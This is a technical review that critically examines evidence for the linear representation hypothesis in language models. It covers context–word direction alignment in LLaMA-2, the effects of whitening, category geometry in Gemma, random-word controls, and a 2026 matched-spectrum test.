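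The matrix $A$ also depends on the unembedding vectors and changes with them under a change of coordinates. The theorem therefore supports linear structure among contexts but does not determine the raw angles between contexts and words. It does imply that, after restricting $A$ to the concepts in question, a set of linear probes $W$ exists with $WA\approx I$. Each probe responds only to its own concept, but it need not point along that concept's direction. If two concepts have the context directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), the probes are (1, −1) and (0, 1), and each has a cosine of only 0.71 with its own concept's direction. Park and colleagues make the same distinction between probes and context vectors in their work on the geometry of the softmax.

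Liu and colleagues checked the relation on several models, including LLaMA-2, with the word pairs from the 27-concept test. For each concept, they computed a difference vector from the model's representations of the words and trained a classifier on the same representations. After they scaled all the vectors to length one, the matrix of inner products between differences and classifiers was close to the identity. But both sets of vectors come from the context space, so the check doesn't compare contexts with unembedding vectors. It is also easy to pass, because a classifier trained on a few examples in thousands of dimensions tends to point along the difference between them, and directions for different concepts are often nearly orthogonal in such a space.

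### Alignment from patterns in the data

Another line of work derives the alignment from the statistics of the training text. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) uses a table with a row for each token and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows the context in the training data and 0 otherwise. The paper then subtracts each column's average from its entries. A singular value decomposition breaks the resulting table into patterns, each with a weight for every token, a weight for every context, and an overall strength, called its singular value.

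They analyse a model with freely adjustable context vectors and a very small penalty on the lengths of all vectors. Training this model in effect factors the table and splits the strength of each pattern equally between words and contexts. Each pattern then has the same direction among the words as among the contexts. This is raw alignment, and it doesn't need a separate token for every combination of concepts.

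But in experiments on simplified text, Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that single patterns were hard to interpret as concepts, while groups of words that agreed in sign on five to seven patterns formed categories such as past-tense verbs or numbers. A concept such as gender may mix several patterns, in different proportions for words and contexts, so its directions in the two spaces need not coincide. Their experiment on GPT-2 doesn't settle whether they do, because they computed the context patterns from the decomposition of the word vectors, which built the link between the two spaces into the method.

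The theory also assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens, but LLaMA-2-7B has about eight times as many tokens as dimensions. When there are fewer dimensions than tokens, Zhao and Thrampoulidis conjecture that a model keeps only the strongest patterns, and a preliminary simulation with a different loss supports this.

If the conjecture is right, it offers another explanation for the near-perfect cosines in the simulations of Jiang and colleagues. For their complete data, the patterns can be calculated exactly. The strongest correspond to the $m$ single concepts, and the next strongest, weaker by a factor of $\sqrt3$, to combinations of two. A model with $m$ dimensions can represent only the single concepts, which makes all the differences for a concept parallel. With enough dimensions for every pattern, the differences would also contain the combinations, and the average cosine between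 two word differences for the same concept would be only 0.27 with two concepts and about 0.05 with seven. This calculation treats the table as what training produces, which is only approximately true. Still, the published simulations lowered the number of dimensions but didn't raise it, so they can't rule out that having too few dimensions produced much of the linearity.

### Structure that appears early and fades

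Long contexts raise a further difficulty because almost every one is unique and occurs with a single next token. In the idealised case where every token is equally frequent, the theory of neural collapse predicts that training ends with all tokens equally far apart. Four words would then form a regular tetrahedron, whose opposite edges are at right angles. The step from "king" to "queen" would be perpendicular to the step from "man" to "woman", so gender would have no shared direction. Each word vector would still point the same way as the embeddings of the contexts that precede it, so words and contexts would be aligned even though concepts were not linear.

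In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on three artificial languages to see how models come to represent meaning. In the simplest language, each of 800 inputs combined a shade of one of two colours with a variant of one of four shapes, and the correct output was one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels carried no information that a red circle has anything in common with a red square.

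Early in training, around the 30th pass through the data, inputs with a shared colour or shape had similar context embeddings. In some models, the correlation with the ideal pattern of shared attributes was close to 1. By 10,000 passes this structure had weakened, and the embeddings had moved towards equal separation. Larger models showed both phases more strongly. Embeddings for the other two languages, which had simple grammars, changed in the same way but kept some of the structure, especially in narrow models trained on the more complex grammar.

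This weakens any argument that relies on the limit of infinite training, including the theorem on raw alignment, because a model's geometry during training can differ from the one it would eventually reach. It is unclear which phase applies to LLaMA-2. Zhao and colleagues point out that language models normally make few passes over the same data, and that short contexts recur with different next tokens, which gives a model direct evidence of which words are alike.

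## Comparing context and word directions in LLaMA-2 directly

If raw alignment holds, a concept's context direction and its word direction should have a cosine close to 1. The steering test couldn't check this because Park, Choe and Veitch never measured a context direction. Jiang and colleagues measured context directions in LLaMA-2-7B using two existing collections of sentence pairs, and compared them with the model's word directions.

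### Translated sentences and word directions

The first collection, OPUS Books, contains sentences from books matched with their translations. Jiang and colleagues took 150 random samples for each of four language pairs (French–Spanish, French–German, English–French and German–Spanish) and removed contexts with fewer than 20 or more than 150 tokens. They subtracted the context embedding of each sentence from that of its translation and averaged the differences to get a mean context difference $\bar\lambda$. For each of the 27 concepts from the word-pair test, they averaged the differences between unembedding vectors to get $\bar\gamma$. The similarity is the absolute value of the cosine between these two means, computed without whitening.

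It is unclear whether the length filter came before or after the sampling. If it came after, fewer than 150 sentence pairs remained. The examples printed in the paper, such as "I hesitated for a moment.", are much shorter than 20 tokens, so they can't have passed the filter as described. The context embedding presumably comes from the last token of each sentence.

For French–Spanish, the paper has a bar chart of the ten most similar word concepts:

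1. French⇒Spanish
2. French⇒German
3. German⇒Spanish
4. English⇒French
5. Six verb concepts, such as "adds"⇒"added" and "add"⇒"adding"

The bars carry no numbers, but the chart's axis is labelled up to 0.35, so the tallest bar is probably close to that.

The matching concept comes first, as the theory predicts. The next three each share a language with French–Spanish, so they should also rank high. The verb concepts are more surprising. They take the top six places among the 23 non-translation concepts, though only ten of the 23 concern verbs. A random order would produce this about once in 480 tries. The verb directions overlap, so they are likely to rank high together, but something in the context difference still seems to favour them over plurals or capitalisation.

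Jiang and colleagues describe the same pattern for the other three language pairs, with relatively high similarity to the matching concept, somewhat lower similarity to related language concepts and low similarity to the rest. English–French and German–Spanish have no language in common, so the context direction for each should have low similarity to the word direction for the other. This would be a sharper check than the French–Spanish ranking, but Jiang and colleagues don't discuss it specifically in their summary.

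### Good predictions already produce much of the ranking

The projection of one context on a word direction is an average of log-odds, as the probing test showed. The same holds for the difference between two sets of contexts. For French–Spanish, $\bar\lambda\cdot\bar\gamma$ is exactly the average change in

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Spanish word}\mid x)}{P(\text{French word}\mid x)}$$

when a French sentence is replaced by its Spanish translation, taken over all the sentence pairs and all the word pairs in the list.

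This number will be positive for any model that can tell French from Spanish. It should also be positive for French⇒German, since moving from French to Spanish text makes French words less likely relative to German ones. It should be near zero for a separable concept such as male⇒female. None of this depends on the coordinates, so the matching concept would rank above a separable one even after the toy model's shear, which reduced a cosine from 1 to 0.10.

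We would expect this ranking from a competent language model whether or not it has raw alignment, so we have to look at the size of the cosine to find out whether the two directions are the same.

### Sentences that differ in one or two words

The second collection is the Winograd Schema, a set of sentence pairs that test common-sense reasoning. One pair is "The delivery truck zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" and the same sentence ending in "slow". Changing the last word changes what "it" refers to. Jiang and colleagues kept pairs in which the changed word comes near the end, and compared every context difference with every word difference. A combination matches when both differences come from the same sentence pair.

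The average similarity was 0.042 for matching combinations, with a maximum of 0.161. For non-matching combinations it was 0.011, with a maximum of 0.081.

It is unclear which vectors Jiang and colleagues compared to get these numbers. They write that they computed "unembedding vectors" for the context pairs and "embedding vectors" for the first token that differs, but in their own notation contexts have embeddings and tokens have unembeddings. The most likely explanation is that they swapped the two terms, and compared the difference between the two sentences' context embeddings with $\gamma(\text{fast})-\gamma(\text{slow})$. But "embedding vectors for the first token" could also mean the context embeddings at that position, or the vectors in LLaMA-2's separate input table.

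On the most likely interpretation of the test, the two sentences are identical until "fast" or "slow", so their context embeddings can differ only once the model has read that word. A positive cosine then means that reading "fast" makes the model more likely to output "fast" rather than "slow" next or soon after the end of the sentence. This could reflect a tendency to repeat words as well as a shared concept.

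Jiang and colleagues also compared the Winograd pairs with the 27 concepts, and list the three highest similarities.

| Words that differ | Most similar concept | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "woman" / "baby" | male⇒female | 0.311 |
| "wide" / "narrow" | small⇒big | 0.309 |
| "short" / "tall" | small⇒big | 0.303 |

The second and third matches make sense. They also suggest that these similarities are absolute values, because "wide" to "narrow" goes from big to small while "short" to "tall" goes the other way. The first match is less convincing, since a woman and a baby don't differ mainly in sex. Jiang and colleagues defend it by arguing that all four words describe attributes of a person.

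All three are much higher than 0.161, the best similarity between a sentence pair and its own two words. Averaging could explain this, because the mean of several word differences estimates a concept's direction better than a single difference does. If the word differences for a concept have an average cosine of 0.1 with each other, as in the earlier rough calculation, a single difference has a cosine of 0.32 with the concept's true direction, and the mean of eleven has a cosine of 0.74.

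This comparison may instead have used the token differences, in which case it compares words with words and doesn't test alignment between the two spaces. "Woman" is very probably in the male⇒female list too. If all word vectors were equally long and at right angles to each other, that one shared word would produce a cosine of 0.15 with the mean of eleven pairs, about half the reported value.

### Far above chance, but far from parallel

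The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. The table gives each result as an angle and as a multiple of this standard deviation.

| Comparison in LLaMA-2-7B | Cosine | Angle | Chance standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| French–Spanish, mean contexts and mean words | about 0.35 | 70° | 22 |
| Winograd, best match with a concept | 0.311 | 72° | 20 |
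| Winograd, matching, highest | 0.161 | 81° | 10 |
| Winograd, matching, average | 0.042 | 88° | 2.7 |
| Winograd, non-matching, highest | 0.081 | 85° | 5.2 |
| Winograd, non-matching, average | 0.011 | 89° | 0.7 |

The non-matching average is almost exactly the average absolute cosine of random directions, 0.012. But random directions would reach the non-matching maximum of 0.081 only about once in 4.6 million tries, and a few hundred sentences provide only tens of thousands of combinations. Some unrelated differences in LLaMA-2 are therefore more similar than chance would explain, and one non-matching combination has twice the similarity of the average matching one.

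The formula for random directions can greatly underestimate the cosines between vectors for unrelated concepts. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computed directions for 1,036 concepts in the inner layers of newer models, and the median cosine between warmth versus coldness and the other concepts was 0.163. These vectors are a different kind from those in the Jiang study, so that number doesn't apply to the Jiang vectors.

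Even a cosine of 0.35 is small compared with the simulations, where the cosines between words and contexts were at least 0.97 with complete data. At 0.35, the word direction accounts for only about 12% (0.35²) of the squared length of the context difference.

The comparison also favors LLaMA-2, because the simulated figures are averages over individual differences, while 0.35 is the cosine between two means, in which much of the noise has already cancelled. French⇒Spanish has 35 word pairs. If their differences have an average cosine of 0.1 with each other, the mean context difference would have an average cosine of only 0.12 with the individual word differences. If 150 sentence differences also have an average cosine of 0.1 with each other, the average for one sentence pair and one word pair would be 0.04. That is about the same as the Winograd average, so averaging may largely explain the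 gap between the two experiments.

### Noise can't explain most of the shortfall

Jiang and colleagues say the low cosines are unsurprising given "the complexity and nuances of natural language", and add that an abstract concept may need more than one dimension. They conclude that the partial alignment "already serves to strongly validate our theoretical insights".

The first explanation works only if the complications are systematic, because random ones average out. With $n$ differences of equal length that have an average cosine of $\rho$ with each other, the mean has a cosine of

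$$\sqrt{\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

with the true direction. For 35 word pairs and $\rho=0.1$, that is 0.89. If the true context and word directions were identical, noise in the context direction would have to account for the rest of the drop to 0.35. The estimated context direction would need a cosine of only 0.39 with the true one, which for 150 sentences means $\rho\approx0.001$. With 50 sentences it would still be below 0.004. The sentence differences would have to be almost unrelated to one another, although every one of them is a change from French to Spanish.

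It would be easy to check whether the context differences for a language pair share a direction. *From Stories to Features* splits the examples for each concept into two halves, computes a direction from each half and uses the cosine between them to measure how reliable the direction is. Jiang and colleagues report neither this figure for LLaMA-2 nor the average cosine between individual context differences, so their experiment doesn't establish that the differences share a direction.

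Systematic differences between the sentences are a better candidate. The paper's examples show that translations can differ in more than language. The German "Ich hasse die Spazierfahrten" (roughly, "I hate going for drives") has no full stop, while the Spanish "No me gusta salir en coche." has one and is milder in tone. Punctuation matters because the last-layer vector is used to predict the next token. The model predicts a new sentence after a full stop, but may predict a verb or a full stop after a noun. Another example has the old-fashioned spelling "ó" for "or" on the Spanish side, so translations can also differ in age. If such differences tend to be consistent across a language pair's sentences, averaging preserves them.

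However, to reduce a cosine from 1 to 0.39, the extra component would need to be 2.3 times as long as the component for language. A component that long may be possible at the end of a sentence, where the next token often gives little indication of the language. Park and colleagues avoided this problem in their probing test by cutting each passage just before a word that reveals the language.

The choice of examples can matter this much in other settings. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares two difference-in-means directions for the same behaviour, computed from different sets of examples. Their cosine similarity was 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. These directions come from inner layers, but the results show there may be no single "context direction" for the word direction to match.

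The second explanation, that language takes up several dimensions, is also plausible. The two means could then point in different directions within the same small subspace. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare the subspaces, which would be necessary to test this. If the explanation is right, it would also weaken the claim they set out to test, since a matched representation is by definition a single shared direction.

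### The missing shuffled controls

Shuffling which Spanish sentence goes with which French one would not work as a control because, as with countries and capitals, the mean difference doesn't depend on the pairing. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about steering vectors. Using translations keeps the subject matter of the two groups similar, but the sentence-by-sentence matching has no further effect on the result.

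One control would be to shuffle the labels by swapping the French and Spanish versions in a random half of the pairs, recomputing the mean difference, and repeating this many times. The resulting cosines would show how much similarity arises from the same sentences when the language difference largely cancels. A second control would use real word pairs with no concept in common, averaged in groups of 35. A third would compare two groups of French sentences from different books, to see whether a difference in style alone gives a noticeable cosine with French⇒Spanish. The French–Spanish cosine of 0.35 would probably exceed those from the first two controls. This is less clear for the Winograd average of 0.042, and the paper gives no standard error or number of pairs for it.

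### Would whitening bring the directions together?

A low raw cosine doesn't count against whitened alignment. Writing $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the unembedding vectors, the whitened cosine for the same two means is

$$\frac{\bar\lambda\cdot\bar\gamma}{\sqrt{\bar\lambda^\top\Sigma\,\bar\lambda}\;\sqrt{\bar\gamma^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar\gamma}}$$

The whitened cosine has the same numerator as the raw cosine, and only the vector lengths in the denominator change. Suppose the vocabulary has a standard deviation of 5.5 along one axis and 1 along the other, and a concept's word direction is (5.5, 1). If the word and context directions align exactly after whitening, the context direction is (0.18, 1). The raw cosine is then 0.35 and the whitened cosine is 1.

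Nobody seems to have published both cosines for the same contexts, in LLaMA-2 or any other model. Comparing them would decide between the two hypotheses, and it requires only the unembedding table and the vectors that Jiang and colleagues already had.

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. It computes directions for truthfulness and utility by adding up the differences between LLaMA-2's responses to contrasting prompts, after dividing each difference by either its ordinary length or its whitened length. The two methods gave nearly the same direction. But both are weighted sums of the same raw differences, so they would tend to agree even if whitening changed angles a lot.

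More relevantly, Nguyen and Leng found that the singular values of the centred unembedding table are tightly clustered in the chat versions of LLaMA-2-7B and 13B. These values are proportional to the vocabulary's standard deviations along its main axes. If they are tightly clustered, whitening changes most angles only slightly and could not raise a cosine similarity from 0.35 to 1 for a typical direction. However, their plot omits the top and bottom 1% of the values, or about 41 axes at each end for the 7B model. Differences between languages could well lie along the largest omitted axes, since whitening had a considerable effect on English⇒French in the 27-concept heatmap.

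Nguyen and Leng also repeated the "king" steering test on the base 7B model with directions measured from contexts. They fed the model each word from the 27-concept lists followed by a space, and took the differences between the resulting vectors. Adding the male⇒female direction at the last layer raised the odds of "queen" over "king", and adding the capitalisation direction raised the odds of "King" over "king". The measured context directions therefore have positive dot products with the matching word differences. As with the translated sentences, this result shows the sign of the alignment but not its size. Dividing the shift in log-odds by the steering strength and the length of the word difference would give the raw cosine, but they don't report it.

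Later studies have done similar work but have not replicated the comparison. Marinov and colleagues projected French and Spanish passages onto word directions in Qwen3-4B. They published the distributions of the projections, but not the angle between the mean context difference and the word direction. Acharya and colleagues computed both kinds of direction for the 27 concepts in several newer models. They compared each kind with the covariance of the unembedding vectors, but did not report the cosine between the two kinds of direction.

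## Category directions and the random-word control

The LLaMA-2 experiments define every concept by pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen". This leaves out most of what nouns mean. For example, no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the method to categories such as animal, mammal and bird. They tested it on Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's LLaMA-3-8B and found the geometric patterns their theory predicts. Satvik Golechha and Nandi Schoots, in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (2024), found much the same patterns in categories made of random words. This result also matters for the LLaMA-2 experiments, because their near-zero cosines come from the same whitening step.

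### A vector for "animal"

Park and colleagues work in whitened coordinates and subtract the average word vector, so the average lies at the origin. Let $g(y)$ be the resulting vector for token $y$.

Steering towards "animal" should make animal words more likely without affecting which animal the model names. Adding a vector $\ell$ to the context embedding changes the log-odds of "dog" over "cat" by $\ell\cdot(g(\text{dog})-g(\text{cat}))$, so this product has to be zero. All animal words must therefore have the same dot product with $\ell$, and by the same reasoning so must all other words. A suitable choice of origin makes the second value zero. The length of the vector is still free, and Park and colleagues choose it so that

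$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot g(y)=\|\ell_{\text{animal}}\|^2\qquad\text{for every animal word } y$$

Word pairs gave only a direction for each concept. When each category's vector also has a length, one can add and subtract these vectors, and the contrast mammal⇒bird becomes $\ell_{\text{bird}}-\ell_{\text{mammal}}$.

The main prediction is a right angle between a category's vector and the step to any of its subcategories:

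$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})=0$$

The step from animal to mammal separates mammals from other animals, and steering towards "animal" shouldn't affect that contrast. For example, animal could be at (1, 0, 0), mammal at (1, 1, 0) and bird at (1, 0, 1). Mammal and bird share the animal component, so the cosine between them is 0.5. The theory therefore predicts large cosines between sibling categories, as well as right angles between a category and the step to its subcategory.

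Park and colleagues also predict that mutually exclusive categories form a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. If three categories lay on a line, moving along it couldn't make one more likely without changing the relative odds of the other two. The prediction is weak because the simplex doesn't have to be regular.

### Nearly a thousand categories from WordNet

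The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges groups of English synonyms in a hierarchy, with "dog" below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". Park and colleagues kept every category with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which gave 593 noun and 364 verb categories. The word lists include plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. Gemma-2B's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, and its vectors have 2,048 coordinates.

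The simplest estimate of a category's vector is the average of its words, but Park and colleagues found that the words' projections on it varied a lot. They used a variant of linear discriminant analysis instead, which looks for a direction on which the words of a category have nearly equal projections:

$$\tilde g_w\propto\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb E[g_w],\qquad \ell_w=\big(\tilde g_w\cdot\mathbb E[g_w]\big)\,\tilde g_w$$

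The mean and covariance are computed over only the words in category $w$, and $\tilde g_w$ has length one. The symbol $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which exists even when a matrix has no ordinary inverse. Most categories have far fewer words than the space has dimensions, so Park and colleagues smooth the covariance estimate first.

Park and colleagues then fitted each category's vector on 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. Divided by $\|\ell_w\|^2$, the projection should be 1 for words in the category and 0 for random words. For most categories, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might get the vector of "Tuesday", the average for held-out words fell to about 0. The results on LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

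This is the strongest result in the paper, though there may be leakage between the fitting and held-out words. If the random split put "dog" in the fitting set and "dogs" in the held-out set, some of the success would come from the similarity of the two forms. Shuffling destroys that similarity too, so the shuffled control wouldn't reveal the problem. If every word had four forms with a cosine of 0.5 between them, and the words of a category otherwise had nothing in common, simple averages would give held-out projections of about 0.5. The reported projections are close to 1, so leakage probably doesn't explain the whole result.

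### Steering between categories

Park and colleagues also steered Gemma-2B along three contrasts between categories, using vectors of length one. For each contrast, they measured the change in log-odds for word pairs from the two categories and for word pairs from a contrast one level down. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over all word pairs.

| Steering direction | Change for its own pairs | Contrast one level down | Change for those pairs |
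|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

As with "king" and "queen" on LLaMA-2, these changes don't depend on the context, which Park and colleagues point out themselves.

The averages in the last column are near zero, as predicted. But under the theory, the change should be zero for every pair, and the spread is close to the 1.4 expected for random word pairs. So steering from plant to animal changes the odds of a particular reptile over a particular mammal about as much as it changes the odds between two unrelated words.

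The large changes are also partly an artifact, because Park and colleagues estimated these vectors from all the words, including the ones they then measured. Suppose two categories each contain 50 unrelated words, with word vectors of length 45, which is typical for 2,048 whitened dimensions. Steering along the difference between the categories' simple averages would change the log-odds by $45\sqrt{2/50}$, or about 9, even though the categories are meaningless. The artifact is smaller for larger categories.

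### Feelings and nonsense

Park and colleagues had illustrated their theory with lists of mammals, birds, fish and other animals. Golechha and Schoots used the same model and published code but replaced these lists with two sets of words generated by ChatGPT. The first set covered six emotions, including joy ("mirth", "bliss") and sadness ("anguish", "melancholy"). The second had five nonsense categories of around a hundred words each. The first of these categories began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly".

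The plots looked much like those for animals. Nonsense categories showed the same right angles within the set of all nonsense words as mammal does within animal, and they also formed simplices. The words for joy were spread around zero on the sadness axis, although Golechha and Schoots expected opposites to point in opposite directions. A longer version of the paper, *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, kept the animal words but replaced Gemma's unembedding table with random numbers. The right angles and simplices remained.

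The nonsense categories may not have been random enough, since a toaster, a penguin and a submarine are all physical things with common English names. In a comment on the first post, a reader reported using tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary instead. These tokens still formed simplices, but the corners lay closer to the centre than those for animals, and the right-angle pattern was less clear. This suggests that distance from the centre carries some information even where the shape does not.

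### What whitening does to any set of words

According to *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, this happens because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, and whitening pushes word vectors further towards orthogonality.

Take $n$ centred word vectors $g_1,\dots,g_n$ in $d$ dimensions. Whitening means that $\frac1n\sum_i g_ig_i^\top=I$.

1. Taking the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of both sides shows that the squared lengths average $d$. Assume that they all equal $d$.
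2. The squared dot products over all ordered pairs, including each vector with itself, add up to
$$\sum_{i,j}(g_i\cdot g_j)^2=\mathrm{tr}\Big[\Big(\sum_i g_ig_i^\top\Big)^2\Big]=\mathrm{tr}(n^2I)=n^2d$$
3. The $n$ pairs of a vector with itself contribute $nd^2$. Subtracting this, and dividing by the number of remaining pairs and by $d^2$, gives
$$\text{mean squared cosine}=\frac{n^2d-nd^2}{n(n-1)d^2}=\frac{n-d}{(n-1)d}\approx\frac1d-\frac1n$$

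This does not depend on what the words mean. The root-mean-square cosine is about 0.015 for LLaMA-2-7B, with $d=4096$ and $n=32{,}000$, and 0.022 for Gemma-2B. These figures are approximate because real word vectors differ in length. Among vectors of equal length, whitened ones have the lowest possible mean squared cosine, so whitening roughly maximises orthogonality.

The zeros in the heatmap of 27 concepts on LLaMA-2 are therefore poor evidence that the model keeps causally separable concepts apart, since made-up concepts would mostly give zeros too. For the same reason, the comparison on Gemma-2B, where the causal inner product produced zeros and the ordinary one did not, is much weaker evidence than it appears. The simplices tell us nothing about the model, because a handful of random points in 2,048 dimensions would almost never lie in a common plane either.

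The calculation fixes only the average squared cosine, so some pairs of words can still have large cosines. Multiplying the average by $n$ shows that the squared cosines of one LLaMA-2 word with all the others add up to about $n/d-1$, or 6.8. In a table of random numbers, each of the 31,999 other words contributes only a small part of this total. In a structured table, "dog" could have a cosine of 0.3 with each of 50 other animal words, which would account for 4.5 of the 6.8 without changing the average over all words. Whitening thus doesn't explain why held-out word pairs project on their concept's direction, or why translation and verb concepts form blocks in the heatmap.

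### The reply, and a right angle that comes from nesting

Park, first author of the category paper, replied under the post. The plot of joy and sadness did not use a vector for joy. When Park estimated one from the critics' own lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, about ten times the chance level, so the two vectors are not orthogonal. Joy and sadness are both kinds of emotion, and the theory predicts a positive cosine between sibling concepts, though any words that appear in both lists would also raise it.

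The longer version of the critique still makes a narrower objection, that individual joy words should have negative projections on the sadness vector. But the theory predicts a projection of zero for every word outside a category, including both "bliss" and "toaster". According to Golechha, Park's group also argued by email that some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. "She felt a sudden wave of" would be an example of such a context.

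Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the group added several to the second version of the paper. These baselines are for the cosine between a category's vector and the difference between its subcategory's vector and its own. This cosine should be zero.

| Vectors | Estimated from all words | Estimated from separate 70% samples |
|---|---|---|
| Real categories | near 0 | near 0 |
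| Shuffled word vectors | near 0 | around −0.2 |
| Real categories, random parent | far from 0 | far from 0 |

The random parent is the least useful of these controls. If $c$ and $r$ are unrelated vectors, then $(c-r)\cdot r\approx-\|r\|^2$, which gives a cosine of about −0.71 when $c$ and $r$ are equally long. Lee and colleagues remark in their survey that the contrast with a random parent therefore shows little more than that $\|r\|^2$ isn't zero. It does show that high dimension alone can't make $c-r$ orthogonal to $r$.

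Nesting can produce a right angle, however, as the shuffled vectors in the middle column show. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* gives an example with six orthogonal token vectors, for the letters a to f, in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and a is also a "lant", a kind of blegg. The post adds the vectors of a category's tokens, which doesn't give a right angle, but averaging them does. The blegg vector is then (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and the step from blegg to lant is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0). Their dot product is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. An appendix to the category paper proves the same for nested sets of random vectors of any size. Every mammal word is also an animal word, so the right angle between the animal vector and the step from animal to mammal would appear even if the words had nothing in common.

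Park and colleagues removed the nesting by drawing a separate 70% of the words for each category, so about 30% of the words used for the mammal vector are missing from the animal sample. For shuffled vectors and simple averages, the same algebra gives a cosine of −0.24 when the subcategory makes up half of its parent and −0.16 when it makes up a quarter, close to the reported value. The cosines for the real categories stayed near zero, and they conclude that the right angle reflects meaning.

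That conclusion is reasonable, but the right-angle result mostly repeats the held-out test. If a mammal word missing from the animal sample still has a dot product of about $\|\ell_{\text{animal}}\|^2$ with the animal vector, then so does the average mammal word. This is the right-angle condition with the average mammal word in place of $\ell_{\text{mammal}}$. So there is good evidence that the words in a category share a component, but little separate evidence that hierarchies have a special geometry. The right angles also depend on whitening. They disappeared on Gemma-2B when Park and colleagues centred the vectors without whitening them.

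The random-word control casts less doubt on the cosines between siblings. In a heatmap of all the noun categories, categories close together in WordNet, such as bird and mammal, have clearly positive cosines. With shuffled vectors, the cosines between siblings drop to about zero, while those between a category and its subcategories remain because the two share words. Neither high dimension nor whitening would make the large values follow the WordNet hierarchy.

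### Lattices and linear maps in 2026

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) describes categories by their attributes instead of their members. Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction and a threshold, and something counts as a bird if it meets the threshold for every bird attribute. The categories then form a lattice, a hierarchy in which any two concepts have a narrowest concept that includes both and a broadest concept that is included in both.

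The paper proves that this lattice exists, but the proof applies to any table of yes-or-no entries, including one made from random directions and thresholds. Only a match with real categories would be evidence about the model, as with the simplices.

To check for a match, Xiong took between 1,009 and 7,704 objects from each of five WordNet domains and had GPT-4o choose the attributes and label the objects. Xiong took vectors from the last layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B and averaged them over the tokens of each object's name, so the test uses context vectors rather than unembedding vectors.

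| Task | Fitted directions | Simple averages | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the object have the attribute? | 70–83% | 50–68% | 45–50% |
| Is one concept a kind of the other? | 57–77% | 51–67% | 33–51% |

The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of positive answers that are right with the share of true cases the method finds. Xiong reports that the fitted directions consistently beat the averages on the second task, but for plants in Mistral-7B the fitted direction scored 57.1% and the average scored 60.5%.

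The controls are inadequate. The food, event and cognition domains each have fewer than 3,000 objects, while the vectors of LLaMA-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates. With more coordinates than objects, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels perfectly, even meaningless ones, so only its scores on new objects are informative. Xiong mentions a training set but doesn't describe how the objects were divided, define the random baseline or repeat the test with shuffled labels. Even a proper division could leak information between the training and test sets, since WordNet lists many closely related objects, such as breeds of dog, that share most attributes and parts of their names.

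Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied chains such as Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. They trained a separate linear map for each level of the hierarchy and each subject area, included names that span several tokens, and compared layers. They evaluated the maps on held-out data, which is a suitable control for overfitting because a map fitted to arbitrary groups would not generalize to new names. However, the maps could still rely on spelling. Many names in Central Asia end in "-stan", for example, so a map could place a new country correctly without the model representing where it is. Refitting the maps with the same names grouped by their endings would show how much of the accuracy spelling can provide.

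## Do the two spaces use different directions? A 2026 test on 17 models

The random-word control showed that whitening makes almost any set of word vectors nearly orthogonal. It did not show whether the particular directions in the covariance matrix carry information about concepts, or whether any rescaling of the same strength would work as well. In May 2026, Acharya and colleagues tested this on 17 open models newer than LLaMA-2, using the causal inner product to carry concepts from one language to another. Random directions worked as well as those from the covariance matrix. They also found that concept directions taken from a model's activations, the vectors it computes from text, lie in a different part of the space from those taken from its word vectors.

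### The matched-spectrum control

The eigenvectors of the word vectors' covariance matrix are perpendicular directions, one for each dimension of the space. Each has an eigenvalue, which is the variance of the vocabulary along that direction, and the list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum. Whitening divides a word vector's component along each eigenvector by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue. For example, if the variances along two eigenvectors are 4 and 1, whitening halves the first component and leaves the second unchanged.

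Acharya and colleagues compared the real matrix with matrices that had the same eigenvalues but randomly chosen eigenvectors. In the two-axis case, such a matrix would still halve a vector's component along one line, but that line would be random. If the causal inner product works because the real eigenvectors reflect how the model organises concepts, the real matrix should do better than the randomised ones.

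The task was to derive a concept's direction in one language from its direction in another, for four language pairs. The win rates were 50.3% and 51.0%, close to chance (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues conclude that whitening acts here only as regularisation, which makes an estimate more stable without adding information about concepts.

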